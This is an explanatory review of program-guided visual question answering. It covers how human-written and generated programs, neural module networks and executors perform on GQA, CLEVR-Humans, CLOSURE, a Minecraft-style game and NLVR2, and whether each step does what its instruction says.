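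Finally, Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the volunteers' programs with plain questions, so the experiment can't show whether writing a program gets a better answer than asking a question. The volunteers could also have written each request as an ordinary question, which the translator could have turned into a program for ProTo to run. If both methods worked equally well, people would have a reason to write programs only when they cared about the steps as well as the answer.

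### Release and reuse

Anyone with the 500 programs could settle some of these questions quickly. Counting the binary answers, for example, would take a few minutes. Zhao and colleagues promised to release their code and trained models but did not mention releasing the programs. They described the collection as groundwork for a larger dataset of program-guided tasks.

That larger dataset doesn't seem to have appeared. The entry for Zhao and colleagues on Papers With Code 2, a community index of machine-learning research, links to official code and lists only the standard GQA test score. As of December 2026, the human-written programs don't appear to be public. No other group appears to have used them or repeated the experiment, so the two scores from 2021 remain the only direct evidence.

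### What a program costs

Zhao and colleagues spent 2,000 dollars on the volunteers, at an estimated wage of 10 dollars an hour. That is 200 hours of work, or 24 minutes and 4 dollars per program. The total probably includes the two cross-checks, in which case writing took only part of that time. If each check took five minutes, for example, a volunteer would have spent 14 minutes on a program and its answer.

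In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) introduce VisProg, a system in which the language model GPT-3 writes short programs that call existing vision models. They motivate it by saying that writing such programs by hand is slow and labor-intensive and requires programming expertise. Yet they wrote programs for 31 GQA questions themselves and called the task easy, since it only required writing down the chain of reasoning for each question.

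The two descriptions are compatible. Gupta and Kembhavi designed the language they wrote in and started from existing questions. Zhao and colleagues' volunteers had to think of a question, express it in someone else's notation, make it complex and supply the answer. So 24 minutes is probably a high estimate for an experienced writer with a clear goal, and a more realistic one for a newcomer.

At 4 dollars each, programs for the 1.7 million questions in GQA's balanced set would cost 6.8 million dollars, so people are unlikely to write the programs for a training set. Human-written programs make more sense as test data, or as a few examples for a machine to imitate. Gupta and Kembhavi, for instance, gave GPT-3 a sample of their 31 programs along with each new question, and GPT-3 wrote the program for that question.

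Writing a program for a single photograph is rarely worthwhile, because looking at the photograph is faster, but a program can save time when it runs on many images. If a person needs ten seconds to answer a question by eye, a program that takes 24 minutes to write and check saves time after 144 images. Searching a large image collection, as Andreas and colleagues suggested, would easily exceed that number.

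Recent work also spreads the effort of writing a program over many uses, but doesn't need a person to write each one. *VisualCoding* (2026) introduces a system that uses a search process to write Python programs from labeled training examples and revise them based on what happens when they run. The system then freezes a successful program and reuses it on new images and questions. It also fits a rule for when to accept the program's answer, to avoid relying on the program where it is likely to fail.

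### Who can write one

Zhao and colleagues warn that an interface that requires programming knowledge could worsen social inequality. Five people completed the task in their experiment, so some people can do it. But the experiment can't show how serious the problem is, because they don't report the volunteers' programming experience or how many programs the parser rejected.

Writing a program that expresses the intended meaning may be harder than learning the syntax. In the notation used here, "the apple on the table" becomes Select(table), Relate(on, apple). A beginner who follows the English word order might write Select(apple), Relate(on, table), which looks for tables on top of apples. The types are correct, so a parser would accept it. A hand-coded executor would return nothing, and the writer might notice the mistake. A learned executor always produces some output, and it might even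 pick out the table under the apple, since its training data contains thousands of apples on tables and no examples of the reverse. In that case, the writer would have no sign that the program was wrong.

*Program Guided Agent*, which introduced the Minecraft-style task that Zhao and colleagues later used, describes a trade-off between natural language, which is more accessible, and programs, which are more precise. The precision helps only when the writer knows exactly what each instruction means.

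With a system like VisProg, the user writes an ordinary sentence and can then check the program the system produces. Checking a program probably takes less skill than writing one, but a beginner who would write Relate the wrong way round might also miss that mistake in the system's program.

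## Human questions turned into programs: the CLEVR-Humans test

The volunteers who tested ProTo wrote programs in the executor's own language. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment in which people wrote free-form English questions about CLEVR's images of simple solids, and a program generator had to translate each question into a program. A wrong answer could come from the translation, from a programming language that couldn't express the question, or from the executor. A person who writes the program directly avoids only the translation errors.

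### The generator and the executor

The generator receives the question but not the image. It consists of two LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sequence one item at a time. The first compresses the question into a vector, and the second uses that vector to produce a program, beginning with the operation that runs last. For "Are there more cubes than yellow things?" it starts with greater_than, then lists the steps that count the cubes and the steps that count the yellow things. Each instruction takes a known number of inputs, so software can rebuild the program's tree structure from the list. The software fills in any missing inputs with the whole scene and discards any extra instructions, so every output becomes a program that runs, whether or not it makes sense.

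The executor is a neural module network with one module per instruction. All the modules have the same kind of input and output, 128 grids of 14 × 14 numbers. A classifier turns the last module's output into one of CLEVR's 28 possible answers. Johnson and colleagues did not supervise the individual steps, and the executor has no decoder for intermediate outputs, so a person can read the program but not the result of any step.

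### Training from answers alone

CLEVR has a correct program for every question, but questions from people don't come with programs. Johnson and colleagues therefore designed a training method that needs only a few:

1. Train the generator on 9,000 or 18,000 of CLEVR's roughly 700,000 pairs of questions and programs.
2. Freeze the generator and train the executor to produce the right answers from the generator's programs.
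3. Train both together on questions and answers, without correct programs.

The third stage needs reinforcement learning because choosing an instruction is a discrete step, and ordinary training can't pass an error signal back through it. The generator samples a program z for a question q, and the executor runs it. The reward r is 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The update then changes the generator's weights in the direction

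```
(r − b) ∇ log π(z | q)
```

where π(z | q) is the probability that the generator gives to the program, and b is a running average of recent rewards. If 60% of recent answers were right, b is −0.4. A program that leads to a right answer then has a weight of +0.4 and becomes more likely, and one that leads to a wrong answer has a weight of −0.6 and becomes less likely.

The reward depends only on the answer, so a program that misrepresents the question still earns full reward whenever its answer happens to be right. On yes-or-no questions, this would happen by chance about half the time.

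On CLEVR's own questions, the system reached 95.4% accuracy with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000, compared with 92.6% for people. But Yi and colleagues found that with 9,000 programs, the generator recovered only about half of the correct programs. Some mismatches may be harmless, since different programs can be equivalent, but the gap suggests that many right answers came from wrong programs.

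### How people wrote and checked the questions

For the new dataset, CLEVR-Humans, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote questions that they thought a smart robot would find hard. They saw some CLEVR questions first, and the answers to their own questions had to come from CLEVR's set of possible answers. Three other workers then tried each question, and Johnson and colleagues removed any question that at least two of them got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing, with one question per image.

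The check probably removed many ambiguous questions and wrong answers, faults of the kind Luo and colleagues found in GQA. The restriction on answers makes guessing easier. *VQA with no questions-answers training* (2018) notes that a guess is right half the time on yes-or-no questions and questions about size.

The test set is also large enough to give fairly precise scores, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, compared with about 4 points for ProTo's 500 human-written programs.

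### Accuracy on human questions

Johnson and colleagues tested each model twice on the human questions, once after training on CLEVR alone and again after further training on the human questions and their answers.

| Model | CLEVR questions | Human questions, before further training | Human questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no image | 47.0% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Image and question, no attention | 54.3% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
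| Stacked attention | 73.2% | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Program generator and executor (18,000 programs) | 95.4% | 54.0% | 66.6% |

The program-based system finished 9.0 points ahead of the best rival, a stacked-attention network that applies two rounds of attention to the image. Before further training, the system's accuracy was 41.4 points lower on human questions than on CLEVR, compared with a 22.8-point drop for the rival, and most of the system's 22-point lead disappeared.

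Johnson and colleagues further trained only the generator, because they thought they had too little data to adapt the executor. The 12.6-point gain therefore comes entirely from different programs, so at least part of the original drop in accuracy came from translating questions into programs. But some of the gain may come from learning which answers are common. The question-only network gained 9.0 points from the same data without using an image, and a generator can benefit in a similar way by choosing a last instruction that returns the most likely kind of answer.

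A later result also suggests that translation matters. In *Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions* (2024), a language model answers each question by working through a chain of simpler ones. This method reached 74.3% on CLEVR-Humans without training on human questions, compared with 59.9% for MDETR, a network trained on template questions.

### Whether the programs mean what they say

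Some translations are exact. For "Is there a blue box in the items?", the generator wrote a program that filters for blue, filters for cubes and checks whether anything is left. CLEVR's questions never use the word "box", so the generator had learned from answers alone that "box" means a cube.

Another worker asked, "What shape object is farthest right?" Johnson and colleagues show the program that the generator wrote. In the order in which the steps run, it is:

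```
Filter(blue)
Filter(cylinder)
Unique
Relate(right)
Unique
Query(shape)
```

Unique takes a set that should contain exactly one object and returns that object. In English, the program means "What shape is the one object to the right of the blue cylinder?" The system correctly answered "cylinder."

The question doesn't mention a blue cylinder, and the generator had no access to the image, so it would write the same program for this question in any scene. Read literally, the program works only if the scene has one blue cylinder and that cylinder is second from the right. In most other scenes, fixed code would stop with an error at one of the Unique steps. The trained modules always produce some output, though, and this sequence of modules may tend to favor objects near the right edge. If so, the program triggers a useful behavior more than it describes the steps.

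A strange program also correctly answered the question "Are all the balls small?" It compares the size of "the ball" with the size of "the small ball", which makes no literal sense if there are several balls. CLEVR's language can express the question properly by counting the balls, counting the small balls and checking whether the two numbers are equal. The generator had the instructions for this but produced a different program that earned the reward.

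The modules respond to their instructions in at least some cases. On CLEVR's own questions, Johnson and colleagues show a few examples in which replacing one instruction, such as "left" with "right", changed both the answer and the parts of the image that influenced it. But these examples are hand-picked and use familiar programs. The human questions have no correct programs to compare against, so we don't know what share of the right answers came from a program that matched the question.

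### Short programs in training, long ones in the test

Johnson and colleagues also tested the system on longer programs than it had trained on. They called a CLEVR question short if programs from its template averaged fewer than 16 instructions, and long otherwise. They trained the system on short questions, with either 18,000 or 25,000 correct programs (the paper gives both figures), then tested it on both short and long questions.

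| Model and training | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention, short questions only | 74.2% | 64.3% |
| Program-based system, short questions only | 95.9% | 55.3% |
| Stacked attention, after training on both | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Program-based system, after further training on both | 95.6% | 77.8% |

On long questions, the program-based system fell 9 points behind the stacked-attention network, which uses no programs. Johnson and colleagues suspected that training had biased the generator toward short programs. One question was whether there were more matte blocks in front of a yellow cylinder than red rubber spheres to the left of a large red cylinder. The correct program has 20 instructions, but the generator produced one with 15, which left out the spheres and counted large red cylinders instead.

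The further training supports this explanation. It used no correct programs and left the executor frozen, so the whole 22.5-point gain on long questions came from the generator. The remaining 18-point gap between short and long questions could come from either part, since the executor had trained only on programs for short questions. Running the executor on correct long programs would have separated the two causes, but Johnson and colleagues don't report that test.

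### Questions the language can't express

Some human questions need instructions that CLEVR's program language doesn't have. One example on the project page for *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) is "What shape is the object reflected in the blue cylinder?", which needs an instruction for reflections. Johnson and colleagues also mention "What color is the object with a unique shape?", which would require a new module or a loop over the shapes.

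Models without a fixed list of instructions adapted better. *FiLM* (2017) describes a network that uses the question directly to adjust how it processes the image. Its initial score on CLEVR-Humans was 56.6%, close to the program-based system's 54.0%, but further training raised it to 75.9%, while the program-based system reached 66.6%. This training changed only the part of each model that processes language. The FiLM paper attributes the difference to the freedom to combine visual features in new ways. MAC, which also uses no programs, reached 81.5% in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018). Many of its remaining errors involved skills that CLEVR doesn't cover, such as judging reflections or relative distances.

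Replacing the learned executor with fixed code barely changed accuracy. With 18,000 programs for training, Yi and colleagues' NS-VQA scored 67.0% on the human questions, and the 2017 system scored 66.6%. NS-VQA is nearly perfect on CLEVR's own questions, so most of its errors here must come from translating the questions into programs or from the limits of the program language. The same is probably true of the 2017 system, although its learned modules can get right answers from programs that fixed code would reject.

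Johnson and colleagues suggested adding loops and conditional branches, and *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) does this by using Python. A language model writes the programs, and a vision-language model judges simple facts, such as whether an object is blue. Accuracy on CLEVR-Humans was 68.5% with a purely logical language and 87.7% after Python's loops, branches and variables were added. Some of that gain may come from fewer programs failing to run. In a separate check, about 97% of NePTune's programs ran without an error, compared with 70% for an earlier system with a stricter logical language. The programs matter less than they did in 2017, since the vision-language model alone scored 86.0%.

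### What remains when a person writes the program

A person who knows the programming language won't write a program that leaves out half the question or refers to a blue cylinder nobody mentioned, but the executor still has to run the program. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) measured how much correct programs help. They trained the 2017 design on CLEVR and tested it on seven kinds of question that combine familiar phrases in new ways. For example, CLEVR uses "the same size as" and "or", but never together. One new question asks for the number of objects that are either cubes or cylinders of the red object's size. They ran each question once with the generator's program and once with the correct one.

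The table gives averages over the seven kinds of question. The last column shows accuracy on the most similar questions from CLEVR itself.

| Executor | Generator's programs | Correct programs | Similar CLEVR questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 modules | 64.5% | 73.8% | 97.3% |
| Redesigned modules | 75.6% | 94.4% | 96.6% |

With the 2017 modules, correct programs recovered only 9 of the 33 points lost. The rest of the loss came from the executor, which had learned each instruction in certain combinations and often failed in others. Correct programs recovered about nine-tenths of the loss with Bahdanau and colleagues' redesigned modules, which pass on a single vector instead of a stack of grids. The benefit of having a person write the program therefore depends heavily on the executor's design.

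Software wrote these correct programs, but a careful person would write equivalent ones. A person can also sometimes work around a missing instruction. Another question on the project page is "How many objects are not purple and not metallic?" CLEVR has no instruction for "not", but it has only two materials and eight colors, so a person could filter for rubber, filter the result separately for each of the seven colors other than purple, join the seven sets with "or" and count the objects. Fixed code would run this program correctly, but the 2017 modules might well fail, because they answered fewer than half of Bahdanau and colleagues' unfamiliar "or" questions correctly even with the right programs.

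## Instructions and program lengths missing from training

People who write programs will eventually want an instruction that was not in the executor's training, or a program longer than any it has run. If the executor is fixed code, a programmer can add the missing function. A neural module network needs a new module, which must be trained before it is useful. ProTo and the Meta Module Network use one shared network for every instruction, so they can at least accept an unfamiliar one.

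### How a recipe becomes a module

The Meta Module Network receives a description of each instruction as a short set of key-value pairs, which Chen and colleagues call a recipe. For example, the recipe for checking whether something is round is "function: verify; type: shape; attribute: round". The network turns the recipe into a vector that guides its attention, so creating a new module only requires giving the same network a different vector.

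If a recipe has K keys and each key has N possible values, there are N^K possible recipes. Three keys with ten values each give 1,000 recipes from only 30 values. Training covers some of these recipes, and a user may want one of the others.

A network can follow an instruction missing from training if the instruction's parts are familiar. Suppose the training programs contain verify_size and filter_shape but never verify_shape. The network can learn from verify_size that "verify" means checking a property of the selected object and returning yes or no, and from filter_shape what round and square things look like. The vector for verify_shape has something in common with the vectors for both, so the network may combine the two abilities. But it might also have learned verify_size as a single unit, in which case that training would help little with "verify" in verify_shape.

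Chen and colleagues use this example to explain the idea, but their list of GQA's functions has no verify_size. The list does include verify_color, which could play the same role.

### Four held-out instructions

Chen and colleagues tested this by removing every training example that contained any of four instructions. Verify_shape checks an object's shape, and filter_location keeps the objects in a given part of the image. Relate_name finds a named kind of object that has a given relation to another, such as a boy beside a ball. Choose_name picks which of two names fits an object.

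The last column shows what share of the accuracy gain from training the network achieved without that training. For verify_shape, training raises accuracy from a chance level of 50% to 74%, a gain of 24 points. The untrained score of 61% is 11 points above chance, or 46% of that gain.

| Instruction | Older module network | Meta Module Network, without training on it | Meta Module Network, with training on it | Share of the benefit |
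|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify_shape | 50% | 61% | 74% | 46% |
| relate_name | 5% | 23% | 49% | 41% |
| filter_location | 50% | 77% | 86% | 75% |
| choose_name | 50% | 62% | 79% | 41% |

The older network has only a randomly initialized module for each of these instructions, so its scores amount to guessing. The Meta Module Network does better on all four, but it is still not accurate enough for a user to rely on. It gets 39% of the yes-or-no shape checks wrong and fails on relate_name more than three times out of four. It may do best on filter_location because GQA has several other instructions about position, such as one for determining whether an object is on the left or right.

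These scores may also overstate what the recipe contributes, because the Meta Module Network receives the English question as well. "Is the table round?" has the same form as "Is the table white?", so the network could use what it has learned about such questions. It would not have the English question if someone wrote only a program. Some answers are easy to guess without the image, since most plates are round.

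When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with verify_shape, ProTo, which receives no English question, scored 65.34%, slightly above the Meta Module Network's 61.88%. ProTo has no recipes, but it represents an instruction by joining the vectors for its words, so it can combine a familiar "verify" with a familiar "shape" in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues don't give ProTo's accuracy on verify_shape after normal training. If these questions are about as hard as GQA's other binary questions, on which ProTo scores 79.12%, leaving the instruction out of training lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

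In all of these tests, the unseen instruction is a new combination of parts that appeared in training. An instruction to count objects would introduce a new part, because no GQA program involves counting. The Meta Module Network starts with word vectors learned from ordinary text, so it would have a vector for "count", but nothing in its training would connect that vector to counting things in an image.

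Language models also have trouble with new operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on basic operations for organizing data and then tested on building a KD-tree, a structure for storing points in several dimensions. Building one requires an extra operation, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. The basic training did not transfer strongly to tasks like this.

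### Familiar instructions in new combinations

Most new programs only arrange familiar instructions in a new way. Bahdanau and colleagues found that a new arrangement alone can cause many errors on CLEVR's simple scenes, even with correct programs. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2022), Yamada, D’Amario and colleagues extended the test to photographs. They wrote software that combines parts of GQA's programs in ways that GQA does not, and used it to create GQA-SGL, a test set of 200 questions.

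They also introduced an executor with a separate small transformer for each kind of instruction, and compared it with ordinary transformers that read either the English question or the program as a string of words. The table includes their results on CLOSURE, Bahdanau and colleagues' test set. All the program-based models received correct programs. The GQA column covers only the four question types that also appear in GQA-SGL.

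| Model | Input | GQA | GQA-SGL | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | English | 67.6% | 47.7% | 97.4% | 57.4% |
| Transformer | Program | 67.0% | 52.2% | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| Meta Module Network | Program and English | 67.8% | 51.0% | – | – |
| Transformer modules | Program | 65.2% | 53.7% | 97.9% | 95.4% |

On photographs, every model scores 11 to 20 points lower when the combinations are new. GQA-SGL has only 200 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too large to tell which of the program-based models is best.

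The differences on CLOSURE are much larger. The ordinary transformer and the transformer modules run the same programs, but the modules score 31 points higher. To find out why, Yamada and colleagues tested different ways of assigning instructions to modules in a simpler version of their executor, which runs the instructions in a single chain. Accuracy on CLOSURE was 93.0% when each of 12 modules handled a random group of instructions, but 68.4% when the 12 modules were assigned by position in the program, so that the first module always ran the first instruction. Accuracy seems to depend on each instruction always using the same parameters, and on other instructions mostly using different ones.

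This suggests that sharing all parameters between instructions, which lets ProTo and the Meta Module Network attempt instructions they have never seen, may also make them worse at running familiar instructions in new arrangements. Nobody appears to have tested either model on CLOSURE, so this is a guess.

*Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on questions and answers alone, without programs. During training, parts of the network's internal representation are swapped, such as the part for a color, and the network is penalized if its output does not change to match. It scores 61.4% on GQA-SGL, compared with 53.7% for the older transformer modules. The test is too small to firmly establish that lead, since the margin of error for the difference is almost 10 points if the scores are independent. Still, the result gives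 no sign that correct programs help a model with new combinations in photographs. Users also cannot choose the steps the network follows.

Networks can fail almost completely on new combinations of familiar transformations. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of small network to transform colored objects on a grid. A sequence of tokens, such as "move up, then rotate", works like a short program, specifying the transformations and their order. The networks got the whole grid exactly right 17% to 81% of the time on pairs of transformations from training, but only 0.0% to 0.1% of the time on new pairs of the same transformations. After training on single transformations and pairs, they got 4% to 8% of three-step sequences right.

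A common error was applying a transformation from training instead of the one specified, for example moving an object right when instructed to move it up. A user could easily miss this error because the output looks like the result of a valid program. More training data did not help, and larger networks were not much better. The networks had about a million parameters each, but Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report similar failures in large language models that had to infer the transformations from examples.

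### Loops and branches in a game

GQA's programs have at most nine steps, and none has a loop or a branch. For longer programs, Zhao and colleagues used the Minecraft-style game that Sun, Wu and Lim had built for *Program Guided Agent*. An agent moves around a small grid, where it can mine wood, iron and gold, place items, and sell them to merchants. It can cross a river only by building a bridge, which uses up one piece of wood. A program in the game's language might look like this:

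```
if is_there[River]:
    mine(Wood)
    build_bridge()
while env[Gold] > 0:
    mine(Gold)
```

Sun, Wu and Lim divide the work among three parts. A fixed-code interpreter steps through the program and tracks the current line. When it reaches a condition such as is_there[River], a trained network checks the map and returns true or false. When it reaches a task such as mine(Gold), a second trained network moves the agent until the task is done. ProTo uses one network both to check conditions and to choose moves, but fixed code also moves its pointer through the program, so neither system has to learn what "while" means.

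Zhao and colleagues tested ProTo on standard programs, on programs of more than 80 tokens (words and symbols), and on programs with more than four If or While tokens. The ordinary transformer in the table reads the program as a string and has no interpreter. The first three rows report models that use only a reward for completing the whole program, and the last two report models that use step supervision.

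| Model | Training | Standard | Longer | More branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Reward | 50.1% | 41.2% | 40.8% |
| Program Guided Agent | Reward | 94.2% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| ProTo | Reward | 97.3% | 91.2% | 95.0% |
| Program Guided Agent | Every step | 96.9% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| ProTo | Every step | 99.1% | 94.4% | 96.3% |

A long program gives the agent more chances to fail, so some decline is inevitable. The training programs in *Program Guided Agent* average 32 tokens. If the standard test programs are about that length, the longer ones are at least 2.5 times as long. With the same risk of failure per token, a success rate of p on standard programs would become p^2.5 on the longer ones. That predicts 86.1% for Program Guided Agent, exactly its score, and 93.4% for ProTo, which scored 91.2%. Token counts are only a rough measure, since loops repeat some lines and branches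 skip others. But the results are consistent with longer programs simply containing more tasks, each about as hard as before.

The original agent's failures also seem to have more to do with movement than with following the program. Sun, Wu and Lim looked at the first task to fail in each unsuccessful run. Tasks that sent the agent to a particular square were the most likely to fail, especially when the square was near the edge of the map.

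### Programs compared with English

Sun, Wu and Lim also compared programs with English instructions. They asked annotators to translate every program into varied, colloquial English. They then trained networks on each version and tested them on standard programs and on a more complex set, whose programs were about twice as long and had more branches.

| Model | Instructions | Standard | More complex |
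|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | English | 54.9% | 32.4% |
| LSTM | Programs | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| Transformer | English | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| Transformer | Programs | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| Tree-structured network | Programs | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| Program Guided Agent | Programs | 94.0% | 91.8% |

Replacing English with programs makes little difference on the standard set. On the more complex set, it adds 6.4 points for the LSTM and 2.7 for the transformer, but the scores come from three training runs each and vary by up to 4.9 points between runs. The interpreter adds far more, about 40 points on the standard set and 50 on the complex one. The networks without an interpreter scored this much lower even though Sun, Wu and Lim gave them the correct answer to every condition, which their own agent had to work out from the map. In this game, then, programs help mainly because fixed code can follow their structure.

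The English translations also lost some of the programs' meaning. One annotator wrote "Place an iron on (7,2) and repeat 4 times", followed by a condition for selling gold. The original program places iron five times, but a reader could think the sentence means to place iron once and then check the condition four times. A program's indentation shows which steps repeat. Program Guided Agent can't run English, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do if a translator first turned the English into programs.

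### Removing Mine(Gold) from training

Zhao and colleagues also removed one instruction at a time from ProTo's training programs, then tested the network on programs that contained that instruction. With Mine(Gold) removed, the network could still learn about mining from other materials and about gold from conditions such as is_there[Gold]. They compared ProTo with a planner, a hand-coded system that parses the program and searches for the shortest path to each target.

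| Removed instruction | ProTo | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mine(Gold) | 59.3% | 11.4% |
| Is_there(River) | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| Agent[Silver] | 77.1% | 46.2% |

(The game's language has no silver. Since the game draws iron as a silver block, the last row probably refers to the condition that checks how much iron the agent has.)

The planner is a weak baseline because Zhao and colleagues had it choose a random legal action whenever it reached the removed instruction. Its 11.4% therefore measures how often a program succeeds when random moves replace Mine(Gold) or when it never reaches that line. For the two conditions, random behavior amounts to a coin toss between true and false, which probably explains their higher scores.

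A real hand-coded planner would not have this problem. Its code for mining wood finds the nearest wood, walks there and mines it, so a programmer could make it mine gold by changing one word. The same planner, with nothing removed, supplied the correct steps for ProTo's step supervision. The result shows that ProTo can generalize to an instruction missing from training, but not that it does so better than well-written fixed code.

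Program Guided Agent would have been a fairer comparison. It represents mine(Gold) with one entry for the task and another for the material, so it could combine familiar parts as ProTo does. Zhao and colleagues don't report its score on this test.

ProTo's 59.3% is well above chance. Even if every planner success came from a program that never reached Mine(Gold), ProTo must have completed at least 54% of the programs that did reach it. But ProTo completes 97.3% of standard programs after normal training, so using Mine(Gold) without training the network on it would lead to many more failures.

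A similar problem occurs in robotics. According to *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), recent work has found that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can perform poorly on new combinations of skills they have learned. The paper proposes extra training on the individual skills that appear in existing demonstrations.

Software generated all the programs in these tests. In the game, it drew them at random from the language's grammar, which can produce odd programs. One mines wood, mines more wood if the agent has at least four pieces of iron, and then places iron on a certain square if there is any gold on the map. A person would more likely write a program with a purpose, such as crossing the river to reach the gold. The 500 human-written programs for ProTo don't test new instructions, because they use only GQA's existing ones.

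## Whether each step does what its instruction says

A network can give the right answer even if its steps went wrong, so finding out whether a program is a reliable record requires checking what each step returned. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked the steps of module networks that ran correct programs on pairs of photographs. Their most accurate network answered 71.2% of the examples correctly, but its steps scored only 0.11 on a measure with a highest attainable score of 0.89.

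### How to score a step

The photographs come from NLVR2, a dataset in which each example has two images and a sentence that is true or false of them. For "All the dogs are black", the program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the two numbers match. Crowd workers had broken each sentence into steps for an earlier dataset, and Subramanian and colleagues used software to turn those steps into programs. These programs are therefore closer to human-written ones than GQA's are, although the networks also trained on programs of the same kind.

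Four of the instructions return objects. Find and filter work like GQA's Select and Filter. With-relation keeps the objects that have a given relation to others, and relocate moves from one object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each of these steps gives every box a probability.

Experts drew the correct boxes for each of these steps in 536 examples. A step selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box matches an expert's box if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. The scores are then:

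- Precision is the share of the selected boxes that match an expert's box.
- Recall is the share of the experts' boxes that a selected box matches.
- F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It is high only if both are high.

Suppose an image has two dogs, and find[dogs] selects four boxes, three around the same dog and one around a bush. Precision is 3/4, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.6. Subramanian and colleagues calculated F1 for each example and averaged the results. The detector sometimes proposes no suitable box, so even steps that chose perfectly among its boxes would average only 0.89.

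The averaging method affects the scores. The table compares the most accurate network with the one whose steps scored best.

| Method | Most accurate network | Best steps | Highest attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over single steps | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, no penalty for near misses | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

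The order is the same each time, and both networks score far below the maximum. With all boxes pooled, only 7% of the boxes that the most accurate network selected were correct. In one example, the `find` step gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the next step returned the correct count of three.

### Why correct answers allow wrong steps

These networks learned mainly from whether the final answer was right, and a step could often do several different things without changing that answer. In the program count(filter[black](find[dogs])), for example, find[dogs] might return only the black dogs. Then filter[black] has nothing to remove, and the count is still correct. The mistake shows up when someone writes count(find[dogs]) and gets the number of black dogs.

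*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut and illustrates it with a self-driving car. The car has a fixed rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and it learns to recognize both only from whether stopping was correct. It can follow the rule perfectly with a "red light" detector that also responds to pedestrians. Then someone adds a rule that in an emergency the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians. If the pedestrian detector never learned to detect pedestrians because the "red light" detector already did, the car may drive at people.

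When someone edits a program, the old program's good results don't show that its steps will work in the new one.

More training on answers may not help. In an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a network has to recognize two digits but is told only that they add up to 10. Nine pairs fit, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and the sum alone doesn't show which is right. One labeled image of each digit can be enough to tell. Marconato and colleagues list four things that determine whether shortcuts are possible: the rules, the training examples, the functions the network can learn and the training objective. Subramanian and colleagues changed the last two.

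### A counting module that does too much

One cause of the wrong steps was the count module. In the most accurate network, this module received the probabilities from the previous step and a vector describing each box. It multiplied each vector by its box's probability, added up the results and passed the sum through a small neural network. The vectors came from LXMERT, which processes the image and the sentence together, so they could already contain much of the information needed for the answer. The count module could then do the work of the find and filter steps itself, so training did little to make those steps correct.

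Subramanian and colleagues tried two simpler modules that don't receive the vectors. The first just adds up the probabilities, so the count can be right only if the probabilities are. This module raised step F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 68.4%. Addition also introduces errors, because two boxes around the same dog count as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each count as one.

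The second module, graph-count, learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones, using fewer than 300 parameters. Step F1 was again 0.28, and accuracy recovered to 69.6%.

Part of the original network's low score may come from the cutoff at 0.5. A flexible counting module can rescale its inputs, so a step could pass on useful information in probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, whereas a simple sum needs values near 0 or 1. Either way, a person looking at the selected boxes would be misled.

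### Words that carry their context

The other cause was how the network represents words. LXMERT gives each word a vector that reflects the whole sentence, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may also contain information about "red". Find[car] might then return only red cars, which would make filter[red] redundant. ProTo's steps could have a similar problem, since each has access to the whole program text.

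For one sentence that mentioned eating, find[llamas] did not select any of the llamas in the photographs. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating, and there were none. When they blanked out every word except "llamas" before computing the vector, the step selected the llamas.

On its own, this change raised step F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 and precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, so the steps selected more of the right objects but also more wrong ones.

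### Training the steps directly

The third remedy was step supervision. Before training on NLVR2, the network was trained on find and filter using GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?", with the correct boxes taken from GQA's annotations. This raised step F1 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy, and combining it with the isolated words gave the highest F1, 0.47.

| Network | Accuracy | Step F1 | Find | Filter | With-relation | Relocate |
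|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Simple sum | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
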